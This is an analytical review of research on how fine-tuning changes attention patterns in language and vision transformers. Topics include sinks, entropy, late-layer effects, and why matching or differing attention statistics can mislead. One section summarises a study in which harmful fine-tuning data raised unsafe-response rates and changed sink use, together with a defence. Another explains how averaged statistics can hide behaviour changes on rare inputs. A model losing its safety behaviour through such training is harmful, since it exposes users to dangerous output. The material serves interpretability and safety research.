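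They also trained probes, simple classifiers that try to read a given piece of information from a model's internal vectors, to detect sentences in which two neighbouring words had been swapped. Fine-tuning RoBERTa in the standard way, with a classifier on the first token, raised probe accuracy in layers 7 to 12 by an average of 5.35 points when the probe read the first token's vector. The gain was only 1.74 points when the probe read the average of all the tokens' vectors.

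RoBERTa's vectors already contained much of this information before fine-tuning, but it was spread over the sentence. During fine-tuning, the first token began to attend more widely and collected it. The attention statistics helped explain a change that might otherwise have looked like new grammatical knowledge. This was possible because Mosbach and colleagues had a hypothesis about one row of the attention pattern and a second model in which they expected a smaller change.

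### Do chat models keep their sinks?

Gu and colleagues measured the sink rate in four base models and their chat versions. The last column below gives each change as a number of heads, out of 1,024 in each of the three smaller models and 1,600 in LLaMA2-13B.

| Model | Base | Chat | Change in points | Change in heads |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaMA3-8B | 99.02% | 98.85% | −0.17 | −2 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92.47% | 92.88% | +0.41 | +4 |
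| LLaMA2-13B | 91.69% | 90.94% | −0.75 | −12 |
| Mistral-7B | 97.49% | 88.34% | −9.15 | −94 |

The paper concludes that instruction tuning (fine-tuning on instructions and good responses) has an "insignificant impact" on the sink. This fits the three LLaMA models but not Mistral, where the share of heads below the threshold rose from 2.5% to 11.7%. That 9.2-point increase is larger than the effect of replacing ordinary text with random tokens in LLaMA2-7B (2.3 points) or LLaMA3-8B (7.8 points).

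The Mistral result is less clear because the sink rate can't show whether the 94 heads fell just below the threshold or lost their sinks almost entirely. The table also lists the pair only as Mistral-7B, although Mistral AI released several versions of that model. Anyone repeating the measurement would need to check that the chat model was fine-tuned from the base model it is compared with.

All four pairs date from 2023 and 2024. LLaMA2's chat models were trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns to produce responses that people prefer, so RLHF, at least, can leave the sink rate almost unchanged. Developers have since added long reinforcement learning runs on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. We can't infer from these results how such training affects the sink. The secondary sinks that Wong and colleagues found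 after heavy mathematical training suggest that a model could keep its first-token sink rate and still develop new sinks elsewhere.

Public checkpoints make this easy to test. Laubrock lists three base models whose developers released a copy after each stage of later training. For OLMo 2 7B, the stages are supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization (which trains directly on pairs of better and worse responses) and reinforcement learning with checkable answers. Apertus 1.5 8B has a similar series. OLMo 3 7B also has a version trained with reinforcement learning directly after pretraining, which could be used to separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of supervised fine-tuning. Gu and colleagues' method needs only 100 texts of 64 tokens, so it would take little computing time to run on every checkpoint.

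### A vision model that kept its backbone's sinks

Sinks can persist through a much bigger change of task than turning a base model into a chat model. DINOv2, an image model that learns general visual features without labels, divides each image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. According to the blog post *Anatomy of Attention Sinks in Vision Transformers*, DINOv2's sinks are the four patches in the top-left corner, whatever the image shows.

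Depth Anything V2 started from DINOv2, and its developers updated all the weights to make it estimate how far away each part of a scene is. It has sinks in the same four positions as DINOv2, but they are weaker. In the blog post's measurements, the ratio of the highest total attention received by any token to the median total fell from 292 to 200. The sink tokens' vectors also shrank, from 48 to 40 times the length of ordinary tokens' vectors.

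The sinks persisted but became a third weaker. A sink rate with a low threshold would probably show no change.

The blog post also explains why the positions are so stable. DINOv2 adds a learned position vector to each patch, as GPT-2 does with its tokens, and the vectors for the four corners are unusually long and similar to each other. When the researchers swapped the position vectors of corner and centre patches, the sinks moved to the centre. Attention to the centre patches rose from 1.0 to 79.8, and attention to the corner patches fell from 80.3 to 1.7. Because the position vectors are the same for every image, training on a new task is unlikely to move the sinks. Finding them in the same positions in Depth Anything therefore reveals little about how it computes depth.

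### Attention to the system prompt

A system prompt is a text at the start of a conversation that tells a chatbot how to behave, for example to answer only in French. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, found that chatbots gradually stop following it over eight rounds of conversation. To find out why, they measured the share of attention that goes to the system prompt. If the prompt occupies the first $n$ tokens, this share at position $i$ is

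$$\pi_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} A_{ij} .$$

In one head of LLaMA2-7B (the 11th in layer 24), the share of attention on the system prompt stayed roughly constant while the model wrote a reply, but dropped sharply from one turn to the next. The paper also compares LLaMA2-7B with its chat version and reports that RLHF increased this share, though it still declined as the conversation went on. The paper plots the comparison but gives no figures for the size of the difference.

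This result should be treated carefully for two reasons. First, attention was recorded while the models generated conversations, so the two models may have read different texts. Second, if the count includes the very first token, as the formula suggests, the system prompt's share also includes the attention sink. Suppose a head gives 0.60 of its attention to the first token, 0.10 to the rest of the system prompt and 0.30 to the conversation. If fine-tuning raises the first token's weight to 0.70 and shrinks the others in proportion, the system prompt's share rises from 0.70 to 0.775, even though every other token in the prompt gets a quarter less attention. Excluding the first token from the count would resolve this second problem.

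There is better evidence that attention to the system prompt affects behaviour. In the larger LLaMA2-70B-chat, Li and colleagues raised the share of attention on the system prompt while the model was running, by replacing $\pi_i$ with $\pi_i^k$ for $k$ between 0 and 1. The model then followed its system prompt more reliably but answered general knowledge questions somewhat less well. RLHF therefore plausibly works partly through attention to the system prompt, but the experiment did not test this.

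### A contrast between harmful answers and refusals

The statistics so far describe one model's attention on one kind of text. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Surgery*, instead measured how each head's sink changes between two kinds of text. They took harmful requests and paired them once with harmful answers and once with refusals. For each head $h$, the "sink divergence" is

$$d_h = \alpha_h(X_{\text{harmful}}) - \alpha_h(X_{\text{refusal}}),$$

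where $\alpha_h$ is the average attention to the sink token, which they define as the token that attracts the most attention over all heads. A positive value means that the head uses its sink more when the text contains a harmful answer.

Researchers fine-tuned models already trained to refuse harmful requests, and varied the share of harmful examples in the fine-tuning data. With Lisa, a method that limits how far fine-tuning can move a model from its starting point, the number of attention heads with positive sink divergence rose from 553 without harmful examples to 580 when half the examples were harmful. The share of unsafe responses under Lisa also rose, from 14.8% when one-tenth of the examples were harmful to 20.1% when four-tenths were.

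Both counts come from fine-tuned models, so they don't measure the difference between a backbone and its fine-tuned version. However, comparing them helps isolate the effect of harmful data, because the model trained without harmful examples serves as the neutral-training control. Any change that fine-tuning causes regardless of harmful content should appear in both models.

However, the increase of 27 heads is small. It would be 2.6% of the 1,024 heads in Llama3-8B-Instruct, one of the three models tested. Counting signs also gives a head with a divergence of 0.0001 as much weight as one with 0.3, so heads close to zero could account for the whole increase. It would help to know how much the count varies between two training runs that differ only in their seed.

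Liu and colleagues then disabled heads from each group by setting their outputs to zero, but they report the result inconsistently. In one sentence they write that disabling heads with positive divergence made the model more harmful and disabling those with negative divergence made it less harmful. They state the opposite in that paragraph's heading, the plot's caption and their later argument. The contradictory sentence is probably a slip, because in the next one they conclude that the positive heads contribute to harmful behaviour. Still, this is their most direct evidence that the heads matter, so readers should check the plotted values or repeat the experiment before relying on it.

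One defence against harmful fine-tuning adds a penalty for positive sink divergence to the training loss. It improved on earlier defences by 5.9 to 11.25 percentage points on three safety benchmarks. This result is encouraging for the method but supports the sink-based explanation only indirectly. The penalty's gradient can change any weight that affects attention, including MLP weights in earlier layers, and those changes could make a model safer for reasons unrelated to sinks.

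### Whether entropy rises or falls in CLIP

Two studies of CLIP, an image model trained on pictures and their captions, show that fine-tuning can make attention more or less focused, depending on the training method and data. People commonly expect it to make attention more focused, because the model learns what to look for.

Xia (2026), in *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP*, compared full fine-tuning with LoRA in 80 runs across two image datasets (satellite photographs of land and photographs of pets), four learning rates and five seeds. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. Xia measured the entropy of the attention from CLIP's classification token to the 49 image patches, and also tested how well each model still recognised objects in CIFAR-100, a dataset not used in the fine-tuning. CLIP scored 60.22%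 on this test before fine-tuning.

| Images and method | Change in entropy, lowest to highest average | Mean CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Satellite, full fine-tuning | −3.99% to +1.83% | 11.28% |
| Satellite, LoRA | +0.68% to +1.50% | 45.13% |
| Pets, full fine-tuning | −3.63% to −1.57% | 8.54% |
| Pets, LoRA | −0.75% to +0.01% | 58.01% |

With full fine-tuning on satellite images, entropy rose by 1.83% at the lowest learning rate and fell by 3.99% at the highest. A researcher who tried only one learning rate could have concluded that fine-tuning raises entropy or that it lowers it, depending on the rate. LoRA always raised entropy on the satellite images, but on pet images it left entropy unchanged at the lowest learning rate and lowered it at the highest.

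An entropy of 3 nats in a row corresponds to attention spread evenly over about 20 patches, and a 4% fall reduces that to about 18. Entropy in individual layers changed much more than the averages. At the highest learning rate on pets, full fine-tuning reduced entropy in the last layer by 20.29%, which would take the same row from about 20 patches to 11.

Under LoRA, attention entropy fell by 11.53% in the last layer but by only 0.75% on average across all twelve layers. If the layers started with similar entropies, the last layer's drop alone would have lowered the average by 0.96%, so attention in the other layers must have become slightly more diffuse on balance.

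LoRA preserved much more of CLIP's general ability than full fine-tuning did at the same learning rates. Some of that advantage comes from runs in which LoRA barely learned the new task, such as the one at the lowest learning rate, which reached only 19.13% accuracy on pets. But at the highest learning rate, LoRA reached 91.91% on pets, slightly better than the best full fine-tuning result, and still scored 51.91% on CIFAR-100.

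In a follow-up, *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning*, Xia (2026) investigated why the sign varied. Layers 7 to 12 determined the sign almost entirely. Their combined contribution had the same sign as the overall change in all 48 main runs and in all 36 runs with a second version of CLIP. The contribution of layers 1 to 6 matched the overall sign in only 27 of the 48 main runs, hardly better than chance.

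Xia suggests that attention spreads out when the evidence for the right answer covers the whole image, as with farmland or forest, and narrows when the evidence lies in a single object, such as a dog. Xia tested this explanation on two new tasks. If it is right, fine-tuning on textures should broaden attention and fine-tuning on traffic signs should narrow it. In the later layers, attention broadened in seven of the eight texture configurations and in none of the eight traffic sign configurations. These results support the explanation well in this version of CLIP, but the pattern was weaker in the second version, where attention also broadened in three of six configurations on pets.

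Sinks complicate the interpretation here too. The blog post on vision sinks found that, in the last layer of CLIP, the classification token attends 56.5 times more to a few sink patches than to regular ones. Setting these patches to zero did not affect accuracy. Xia removed the classification token's attention to itself before computing entropy, but a few sink patches could still dominate the result. In Xia's example image of a traffic sign, attention after full fine-tuning collapsed onto a single patch. Entropy can't distinguish a patch that contains the sign from a sink.

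The follow-up also tested whether the entropy change predicts how much general ability a model loses. Among runs with the same dataset and method, the two were closely related, with an average absolute rank correlation of 0.86. Across all 48 runs, the correlation fell to 0.36. Full fine-tuning and LoRA on satellite images raised entropy by almost the same amount, 0.99% and 0.98%, but the fully fine-tuned models kept 41.2% of their CIFAR-100 accuracy and the LoRA models kept 86.4%. GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 also had nearly the same entropy but very different abilities.

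Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares internal vectors directly, was a much better measure of whether fine-tuning had damaged CLIP's general abilities. CKA measures how similarly two models arrange the same set of inputs, with 1 meaning no change. Its correlation with retained accuracy was 0.96 over all runs and 0.95 on the two new tasks.

### Do late layers really change most?

BERT, RoBERTa and CLIP all showed their largest attention changes in the later layers. Širca, Alimardani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, report a similar pattern in two models of electroencephalography (EEG), the recording of brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. They compared the attention maps of REVE and NeuroRVQ before and after full fine-tuning. The maps overlapped in early layers and diverged at about the depth where the fine-tuned vectors became better at distinguishing the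 task's categories.

The two EEG models differed after that point. On a task about hand and foot movements, attention in REVE's later layers focused on the relevant brain regions. In NeuroRVQ, attention focused on those regions in the middle layers, then shifted towards the back of the head in the later layers. Širca and colleagues compared the maps by eye, so their result supports the general location of the change but doesn't measure its size.

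The late-layer pattern may have little to do with the layers' function. Training computes how each weight should change by working backwards from the model's output, and later layers often receive larger updates. Their attention may change more simply because their weights move further.

Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, tested this explanation for internal vectors, though not for attention, in 240 fine-tuning runs on 15 models. For each run, Billa compared the vectors before and after fine-tuning at seven depths, using Procrustes distance, which is the difference that remains after rotating one set of vectors to fit the other as closely as possible. Billa then fitted a straight line to the seven distances, where a positive slope means that later layers changed more. The slope was positive in 189 of 190 runs with ordinary training methods.

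Billa then repeated some of the runs with updates of equal relative size. After every training step, the code rescaled each layer's update $\Delta W_\ell$ so that

$$\frac{\lVert \Delta W_\ell\rVert}{\lVert W_\ell\rVert} = 0.001$$

in every layer. If larger updates were the only reason for the late-layer pattern, the slope should disappear. The table shows the results for further training on each model's original objective, which means filling in masked words for BERT and predicting the next token for the others.

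| Model | Slope with ordinary updates | Slope with equal updates |
|---|---:|---:|
| BERT-base | 0.265 | 0.238 |
| OPT-125m | 0.208 | 0.296 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.513 | 0.605 |
| CodeGen-350M | 0.272 | 0.160 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.131 | 0.000 |

The slope disappeared in Pythia, shrank in CodeGen and remained in the other three models. In each layer of Pythia and CodeGen, attention and the MLP run in parallel on the same input, whereas in the other models the MLP receives the output of attention. This difference can't fully explain the results, because a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters did show the slope (0.265). The slope also depended on the training objective. With SimCSE, which trains a model to produce useful vectors for whole sentences, the slope vanished or became negative in all four models that predict the next token, but not in BERT.

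Update sizes therefore explain the late-layer pattern in some cases but not in others. Even where they do not, the pattern need not mean that later layers are more specialised for the task, because the vectors in each layer contain the effects of changes in all the layers before it. If each layer added an independent change of the same size, the total change after $\ell$ layers would grow with $\sqrt{\ell}$. The input to layer 12 would then have changed $\sqrt{11}$ (about 3.3) times as much as the input to layer 2.

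This build-up also affects attention, because later heads compute their queries and keys from the changed vectors. To separate the two effects, one can apply the fine-tuned query and key weights to the backbone's own vectors in each layer, so that any remaining difference in attention comes from that layer's weights alone. Combining this with Billa's equal updates would give a much fairer test of whether late attention adapts most.

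Attention sinks may also have distorted some of Billa's results. In GPT-2 and OPT, 98% to 100% of the total change (measured with CKA) appeared in the last layer. Billa averaged the vectors of all tokens in each text. In models with strong sinks, the first token's vector can be so large that it dominates this average through the middle layers and masks changes in the other tokens. That vector usually shrinks near the output, so the masked changes would become visible there. Repeating the measurement without the first token would show how much of the concentration in the last layer is due to this effect.

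Billa's runs did not include instruction tuning or RLHF, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to chat models. The change may also start somewhere other than where it is largest. Laubrock, for example, traced a changed readout to early-layer weights.

### What holds across the studies

Attention to fixed tokens or positions mostly survives fine-tuning, as with BERT's special tokens, the first token in the three LLaMA models and the corner patches of DINOv2. These patterns depend little on content, so their survival is unsurprising. In Mistral, however, nearly a tenth of the heads crossed the sink threshold, and the cause is still unclear.

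Measures that the researchers had matched to the task showed the clearest changes. Mosbach and colleagues looked at the one token the classifier read, and Xia looked at the layers that direct CLIP's attention to objects or textures. Changes averaged over a whole model were small even when single layers changed a lot.

Fine-tuning did not change attention entropy in a consistent direction across these comparisons. Entropy rose for RoBERTa's first token and for CLIP on textures, and fell for CLIP on pets and traffic signs. On satellite images, changing only the learning rate could determine whether it rose or fell. A claim that fine-tuning "sharpens" or "broadens" attention therefore needs to specify the task, the training method and the learning rate.

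The late-layer pattern in attention is well supported for models that read the whole input at once and pass their final vectors to a classifier. There is much less evidence for chat models. Gu and colleagues give one sink rate per model, and the comparison of system-prompt attention is a single plot. A large change in a head's attention also doesn't prove that the head matters for the new behaviour. In September 2026, Li, Sen and colleagues examined whether such heads do matter.

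## When the statistics match: why the computation may still have changed

Li, Sen and colleagues compared layers rather than single heads, and found that the layers whose attention changed most were often not the ones that mattered most for the task. A layer can therefore be important to a fine-tuned model even if its attention has hardly changed. Still, when the attention statistics of two models match, it is tempting to conclude that fine-tuning left the computation alone. That conclusion needs three premises:

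1. If the statistics match on the test texts, both models attend to the same tokens on every input that matters.
2. If both models attend to the same tokens, their heads pass on the same information.
3. If their heads pass on the same information, the rest of each model does the same thing with it.

Each of these can be false.

### Same weights, different values

Suppose a model has to judge whether a review is positive or negative, and the whole review is two tokens long: "great film". At the second token, one head gives 0.9 of its attention to "great" and 0.1 to "film". Its OV part turns "great" into a vector that raises the score of "positive" by 2 relative to "negative", and turns "film" into a vector that favours neither. If nothing else affects the answer, "positive" leads by

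$$0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 0 = 1.8,$$

which gives it a probability of 86%.

Suppose fine-tuning reverses the sign of $W_O$ and changes nothing else. The lead becomes −1.8, the probability of "positive" falls to 14%, and the model classifies the review as negative. The attention row is still (0.9, 0.1), so sink mass, previous-token attention, mean distance and entropy are unchanged, and the JS divergence between the rows before and after fine-tuning is zero.

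A rank-1 LoRA adapter could change a head's output without changing its attention pattern. If the value vector of "great" points along a unit vector $e$, adding $-2W_O e e^\top$ to $W_O$ reverses what the head writes for "great" and has no effect on values at right angles to $e$. Training will rarely reverse a sign this neatly, but smaller changes to the values also alter the output without altering the pattern.

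To separate the two kinds of change in general, let $u_j = W_O v_j$, which is what the head would write if it gave all its attention to token $j$. The head's output is then $\sum_j A_{ij}u_j$. With $F$ for the fine-tuned model and $B$ for the backbone, the difference in output is

$$h_i^F - h_i^B = \sum_j A_{ij}^F\,(u_j^F - u_j^B) + \sum_j (A_{ij}^F - A_{ij}^B)\,u_j^B .$$

The first sum comes from changed values and the second from changed attention. If the attention patterns match, the second sum is zero, but the first can be any size. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) splits head outputs in the same way to compare a model before and after researchers inject a concept into its activations.

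Pretrained models already use their values to control how much each token contributes. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) measured the length of $u_j$ in BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages. In one head, the longest vector was about 13 times as long as the shortest, so two tokens with equal attention weights could contribute very different amounts. The separator token received heavy attention but contributed little, because its vector tended to be short where its attention weight was high.

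BERT also reduces the influence of common words almost entirely through their value vectors. The rarer a word was, the longer its value vector tended to be (rank correlation 0.75), while its attention weight was nearly unrelated to its frequency (0.06). If fine-tuning taught a model to reduce the influence of some other class of words in the same way, the attention statistics might not change at all.

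Kobayashi and colleagues propose multiplying each attention weight by the length of $u_j$. This measures contribution better than the weight alone, but it would miss the reversal in the "great film" example because $u_j$ and $-u_j$ have the same length. Computing the first sum in the formula above would reveal the reversal, and requires only values and output weights that both models already have.

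Some fine-tuning methods are designed to change only the values, and *Selective LoRA for Visual Tokens and Attention Heads* reports that changing the keys instead consistently made results worse.

### Changes after the last attention step

Changing an MLP can affect attention patterns only in later layers, and no attention heads come after the last MLP. Any change fine-tuning makes to the last MLP or the unembedding therefore has no effect on attention patterns, as long as both models read the same text and the unembedding doesn't share weights with the input embedding.

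This may sound like a minor loophole, but training can achieve a lot there. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, froze all of a model's weights and used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems to train a single vector, which they added to the residual stream at every position. In one version, they added it just after the last layer's attention step. No attention weight in the model can change in that case. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks:

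| What training changed | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing, tokens sampled at random from the model's probabilities | 14.3% | 11.7% |
| Nothing, most probable token always chosen | 24.8% | 21.5% |
| One vector after the last attention step | 38.8% | 19.9% |
| All weights | 43.8% | 26.4% |

Sinii and colleagues tested the trained models with random sampling, so the first row is their starting point. From there, the vector gave Qwen 83% of the improvement from full fine-tuning. Some of that could come from making the model's choices less random, since always choosing the most probable token (greedy decoding) also helps a lot. But the vector scores 14 points higher than greedy decoding in Qwen. In Llama it scores slightly lower, so the Llama result is much weaker evidence that the vector did more than reduce randomness.

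A vector added after the whole last layer, where it acts directly on the unembedding, raised Qwen to 29.4%. It mainly made the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". Appending "To" to each prompt without training the model produced about three quarters of the gain. The models with and without the vector have identical attention when they read the same text, but their attention could differ a lot on their own answers, because a different first word leads to a different answer.

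These results show that a large improvement is possible without any change in attention on the same text, though full fine-tuning may work differently.

### Copying attention without copying the rest

Another way to test how much of a model's computation its attention patterns determine is to give two models the same patterns and let everything else differ. Ponnock (2026), in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, did this with small image classifiers. One group started from random weights and learned both to classify images and to reproduce a pretrained teacher's attention patterns. Another group started from the teacher's weights and had ordinary fine-tuning.

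The copied attention almost exactly matched the teacher's. Its average entropy was 3.61, against 3.60 in the teacher, and the cosine similarity of the patterns was 0.99. The average KL divergence from the teacher was 0.017 nats, compared with 1.65 nats for the fine-tuned models. By this measure, the fine-tuned models, which had inherited the teacher's weights, looked far less like the teacher than models that had learned their values and MLPs from scratch.

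The three models with copied attention had almost the same attention statistics, but they stopped training at different times and their accuracies differed by up to 5.6 percentage points. They also performed worse than the fine-tuned models on unusual images, such as sketches. Ponnock attributes much of that gap to stopping training too early, because the gap fell below the study's threshold in two of three cases once training ran its full course. The experiment is good evidence that models with the same attention can differ in ability, but it doesn't show that copied attention leaves a lasting weakness.

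Copying a teacher's attention can even make a student model less accurate. *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested teachers from 11 families of image models. With four of the families, the students were up to 5.1 points less accurate than students trained without a teacher. Giving the students architectural parts that only the teachers had reversed the failure in all four. A fine-tuned model normally keeps its backbone's architecture, so this mismatch shouldn't arise, but the result shows that the usefulness of an attention pattern depends on the network around it.

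### A complete change on 1% of inputs

In the examples so far, the attention patterns themselves match. In practice, usually only their averages are shown to match, which can happen even when the patterns change a lot on a few inputs.

If a head's score changes by $\delta$ on a share $f$ of the texts and stays the same on the rest, its average changes by $f\delta$. For example, if a head's previous-token attention falls from 0.90 to 0.10 on 1% of texts and stays the same on the rest, its average falls by 0.008.

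If 1% of texts are affected, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of including none of them, because $0.99^{100}$ is about 0.37. Even if the unaffected texts added no noise, a test at the 5% level would need about 780 texts for an 80% chance of detecting the fall in the average.

A larger sample doesn't help detect a change on rare inputs if the researcher applies an equivalence margin to the average. Previous-token attention and sink mass both lie between 0 and 1, so with a margin of 0.03, a head could switch from one extreme to the other on nearly 3% of inputs and the averages would still count as equivalent. Those inputs could include every one on which the behaviour changed. Requests for instructions on making a weapon, for instance, make up far less than 3% of ordinary text.

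It helps to look at the largest differences as well as the average. In a sample of 1,000 texts, about ten would show a fall of 0.8, which would be obvious in a list of the texts where the head changed most. The list should cover individual rows as well as whole texts. This works only if the sample contains inputs that trigger the change, which is another reason to include prompts on which the two models behave differently.

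### One head, three behaviours

A head can have several unrelated functions, which makes its average harder to interpret. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, describe a tool built at Anthropic for viewing what a single head does across a wide range of texts. One of the heads they examined in Claude Haiku 3.5 was already known for helping the model keep track of line length. They found that it does three things:

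- From a newline, it attends to the previous newline.
- In long words that the tokeniser splits, it attends from the second part to the first, as from "ability" to "interpret".
- In years from 1000 to 1999, which the tokeniser also splits, it attends from the last three digits to the first, as from "776" to "1".

The queries, keys and outputs for the three behaviours formed separate clusters, which suggests that the head treats them differently as well.

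The head attends one token back for both split words and years, so both behaviours add to its average previous-token attention. As an invented example, suppose 4% of the tokens in a text complete a split word and 0.2% complete a year. If the head gives the previous token all its attention in these cases and none elsewhere, its average is 0.042. If fine-tuning removed the year behaviour completely, the average would fall to 0.040. It would also fall to 0.040 if fine-tuning left the year behaviour intact and slightly weakened the attention on split words, from 1 to 0.95.

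The choice of test texts can also hide a change. When Luger and colleagues tried different years in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986. They hadn't noticed this limit when they looked at the head's attention patterns. So a comparison on recent news articles might include hundreds of dates but rarely trigger the behaviour.

The token a head attends to can be a poor guide to what the head is using, as another head in the same model shows. This head tends to attend between places that don't belong together, such as from a country's name to a city in a different country. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, it attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh", with a weight of 0.87. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08.

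An earlier head attended from the word "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and wrote information about Zambia into the residual stream at "a". A later head responded to that information, even though the word "a" itself has nothing to do with Zambia.

If fine-tuning changed what the earlier head writes at "a", the later head might stop attending there, and the comparison would find a difference. But if the change didn't affect the part that the later head's keys depend on, that head would attend to "a" with the same weight as before and could still receive different information.

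Luger and colleagues studied only a handful of heads, and picked some of them because their behaviour was easy to see. They report that they found the head with three behaviours after little searching and expect more exist, but nobody yet knows what share of heads are like this.

### GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2

Faumi and Sumanathilaka's comparison of GPT-2 with DistilGPT-2 is the clearest published example of two models having similar attention statistics even though one has lost an ability. On children's stories, the models had similar attention entropy (2.001 and 2.094 bits), and their depth-matched attention patterns had an average cosine similarity of 0.894. But in the sentences about Tom giving Anna a book, DistilGPT-2 preferred the right name only 35.2% of the time, compared with 94.8% for GPT-2.

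On this task, called indirect object identification, GPT-2 scored the right name 2.94 higher than the wrong one on average, while DistilGPT-2 scored it 0.47 lower. Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest that DistilGPT-2 may simply favour the name that occurs more often, though they didn't test this.

GPT-2 solves the task with a well-studied circuit. Some heads detect that "Tom" has occurred twice, others steer attention away from it, and "name-mover" heads in layers 9 to 11 attend to "Anna" and copy it to the output. Layer 9 of GPT-2 raised the right name's lead by 2.74, while no layer of DistilGPT-2 raised it by more than 0.017. None of the DistilGPT-2 heads whose patterns best matched those of the name-movers attended selectively to the right name. This is strong evidence that the original circuit is gone, although DistilGPT-2 could still have a different, weaker mechanism.

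DistilGPT-2 also kept most of GPT-2's ability to continue prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. Accuracy fell only from 94.0% to 87.3%. In GPT-2, head 9.1 (layer 9, head 1) does an important part of the comparison. In DistilGPT-2, head 4.1 had almost the same attention pattern as head 9.1, with an average correlation of 0.945, and the largest contributions to the answer had also moved from layer 9 to layer 4.

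DistilGPT-2 began training as a copy of every other layer of GPT-2. If layer 9 was copied and became layer 4, then head 4.1 started out as head 9.1 and only its layer number changed. The matching head number makes this quite likely. It is a simpler explanation than the paper's, which is that DistilGPT-2 actively remapped the circuit into its shallower stack.

Inheriting weights from GPT-2 would also help explain why DistilGPT-2's attention patterns are so similar to GPT-2's. Fine-tuning is similar in that the new model also starts with the old one's weights. But inheritance raises a problem for the paper's account of how the name circuit was lost. Faumi and Sumanathilaka used GPT-2's head numbers to locate the circuit's early heads in DistilGPT-2, but a head in layer 4 of DistilGPT-2 probably comes from a much later layer of GPT-2, so they may have tested the wrong heads. The drop in accuracy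 doesn't depend on which heads they tested.

On the prompts where DistilGPT-2 failed, attention to the names differed, and measuring attention to the correct name was enough to detect this, so the case isn't an example of identical attention with different values.

Some general measures also differed. In layer 1, previous-token attention was about 0.36 in DistilGPT-2 and 0.24 in GPT-2. DistilGPT-2 was also clearly worse at predicting the stories, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 17.55, compared with 11.54 for GPT-2. Measures other than entropy and cosine similarity therefore gave reason to expect differences elsewhere.

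This case is limited mainly because DistilGPT-2 has six layers instead of twelve. Training it involved removing half of GPT-2's heads, which fine-tuning doesn't do. A circuit that needs several steps in sequence may fail just because too few layers remain. The comparison shows that a model can lose a circuit while its averages stay similar, but not how often this happens in fine-tuning.

### Rewiring during ordinary fine-tuning

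There is some evidence that fine-tuning reorganises circuits in models that keep all their layers. Wang, Hu and colleagues used LoRA to train Pythia-1.4B on five kinds of mathematics problem it had handled badly (*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, 2025). At each of several points in training, they estimated how much every connection between components contributed to the answer, and kept the top 5% as the circuit.

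The components in the circuit stayed largely the same, but the connections between them changed two to three times as much in the three tasks for which the paper's main text gives the comparison. For example, a head could remain in the circuit but take its input from a different MLP. Attention statistics describe which positions in the text each head attends to, but not which earlier components produced the information there, so they could easily miss this kind of rewiring.

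Components look more stable than connections partly because of the method, which keeps a component in the circuit as long as any one of its connections remains. Wang and colleagues also didn't measure attention. Their results make it plausible that a circuit can be rewired while attention statistics stay the same, but confirming this would require measuring connections and attention statistics in the same models.

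### What a match does support

A match in a well-run comparison supports only the conclusion that fine-tuning did not cause a large, general change in where the heads attend on the inputs tested. "Large" here means larger than the smallest change the comparison could detect, so the conclusion depends heavily on the positive control and the confidence intervals.

Matching statistics still count against the idea that fine-tuning works by broadly redirecting attention, for instance by making most heads attend far more to the instruction. They are also some evidence that changes in early layers haven't greatly altered the queries and keys of later heads on the inputs tested.

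A match in attention statistics does not support the view that fine-tuning worked through the MLPs, because changes to the value vectors, the readout or attention on rare inputs would also fit the result. Attention statistics can establish, for example, that no head's average sink mass changed by more than 0.03 on 200 held-out contracts. Showing that fine-tuning did not change how the model processes contracts would require evidence about what the heads pass on and what the model does with it.

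## When the statistics differ: why attention may not be the cause

Even if a well-run comparison finds that fine-tuning changed where a model attends, and by much more than it varies between two seeds, that change may not be why the model behaves differently. The attention pattern may have changed only because something earlier in the model did, and the new pattern may have little effect on the answer.

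### A pattern can change while its own weights stay frozen

Suppose that fine-tuning a two-layer model trained only the MLP in the first layer. A head in the second layer attends from the last position of a three-token text.

1. In the first layer, the heads attend exactly as they did in the backbone.
2. The retrained MLP responds more strongly to the second token and adds a larger vector to the residual stream there.
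3. The second-layer head's frozen key matrix turns that input into a different key, which raises the second token's score from 1 to 3. The scores of the first and third tokens stay at 2 and 0.
4. The softmax turns these scores into weights, and the second token's weight rises from 0.24 to 0.71.

The head now attends to the second token almost three times as much, though fine-tuning changed none of the head's weights.

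The new pattern's effect depends on what the head passes on. Suppose the second token's value raises the right answer's score by 4 and the other values don't affect it. The head's contribution then grows from 0.98 to 2.82, and restoring the old attention pattern would undo the whole gain of 1.84.

Suppose instead that every token's value raises the score by 1 in both models. The head contributes 1 under either pattern, because its weights always sum to 1. The right answer could still gain 1.84 if another head in the same layer, with its own pattern unchanged, carried the MLP's new output to the last position. Restoring the first head's old pattern would then have no effect on the score.

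In both cases, the effect of fine-tuning begins in the MLP. The change in the first head's attention is the same size across the two cases, and so is the change in the answer's score. But the change in attention passes the effect on to the score in only one case, and is a by-product in the other.

A researcher can check for an upstream cause by applying the backbone's query and key weights to the fine-tuned model's vectors, which reverses the weight swap suggested earlier for late layers. If this reproduces the fine-tuned model's attention pattern, the head's own weights did not cause the change.

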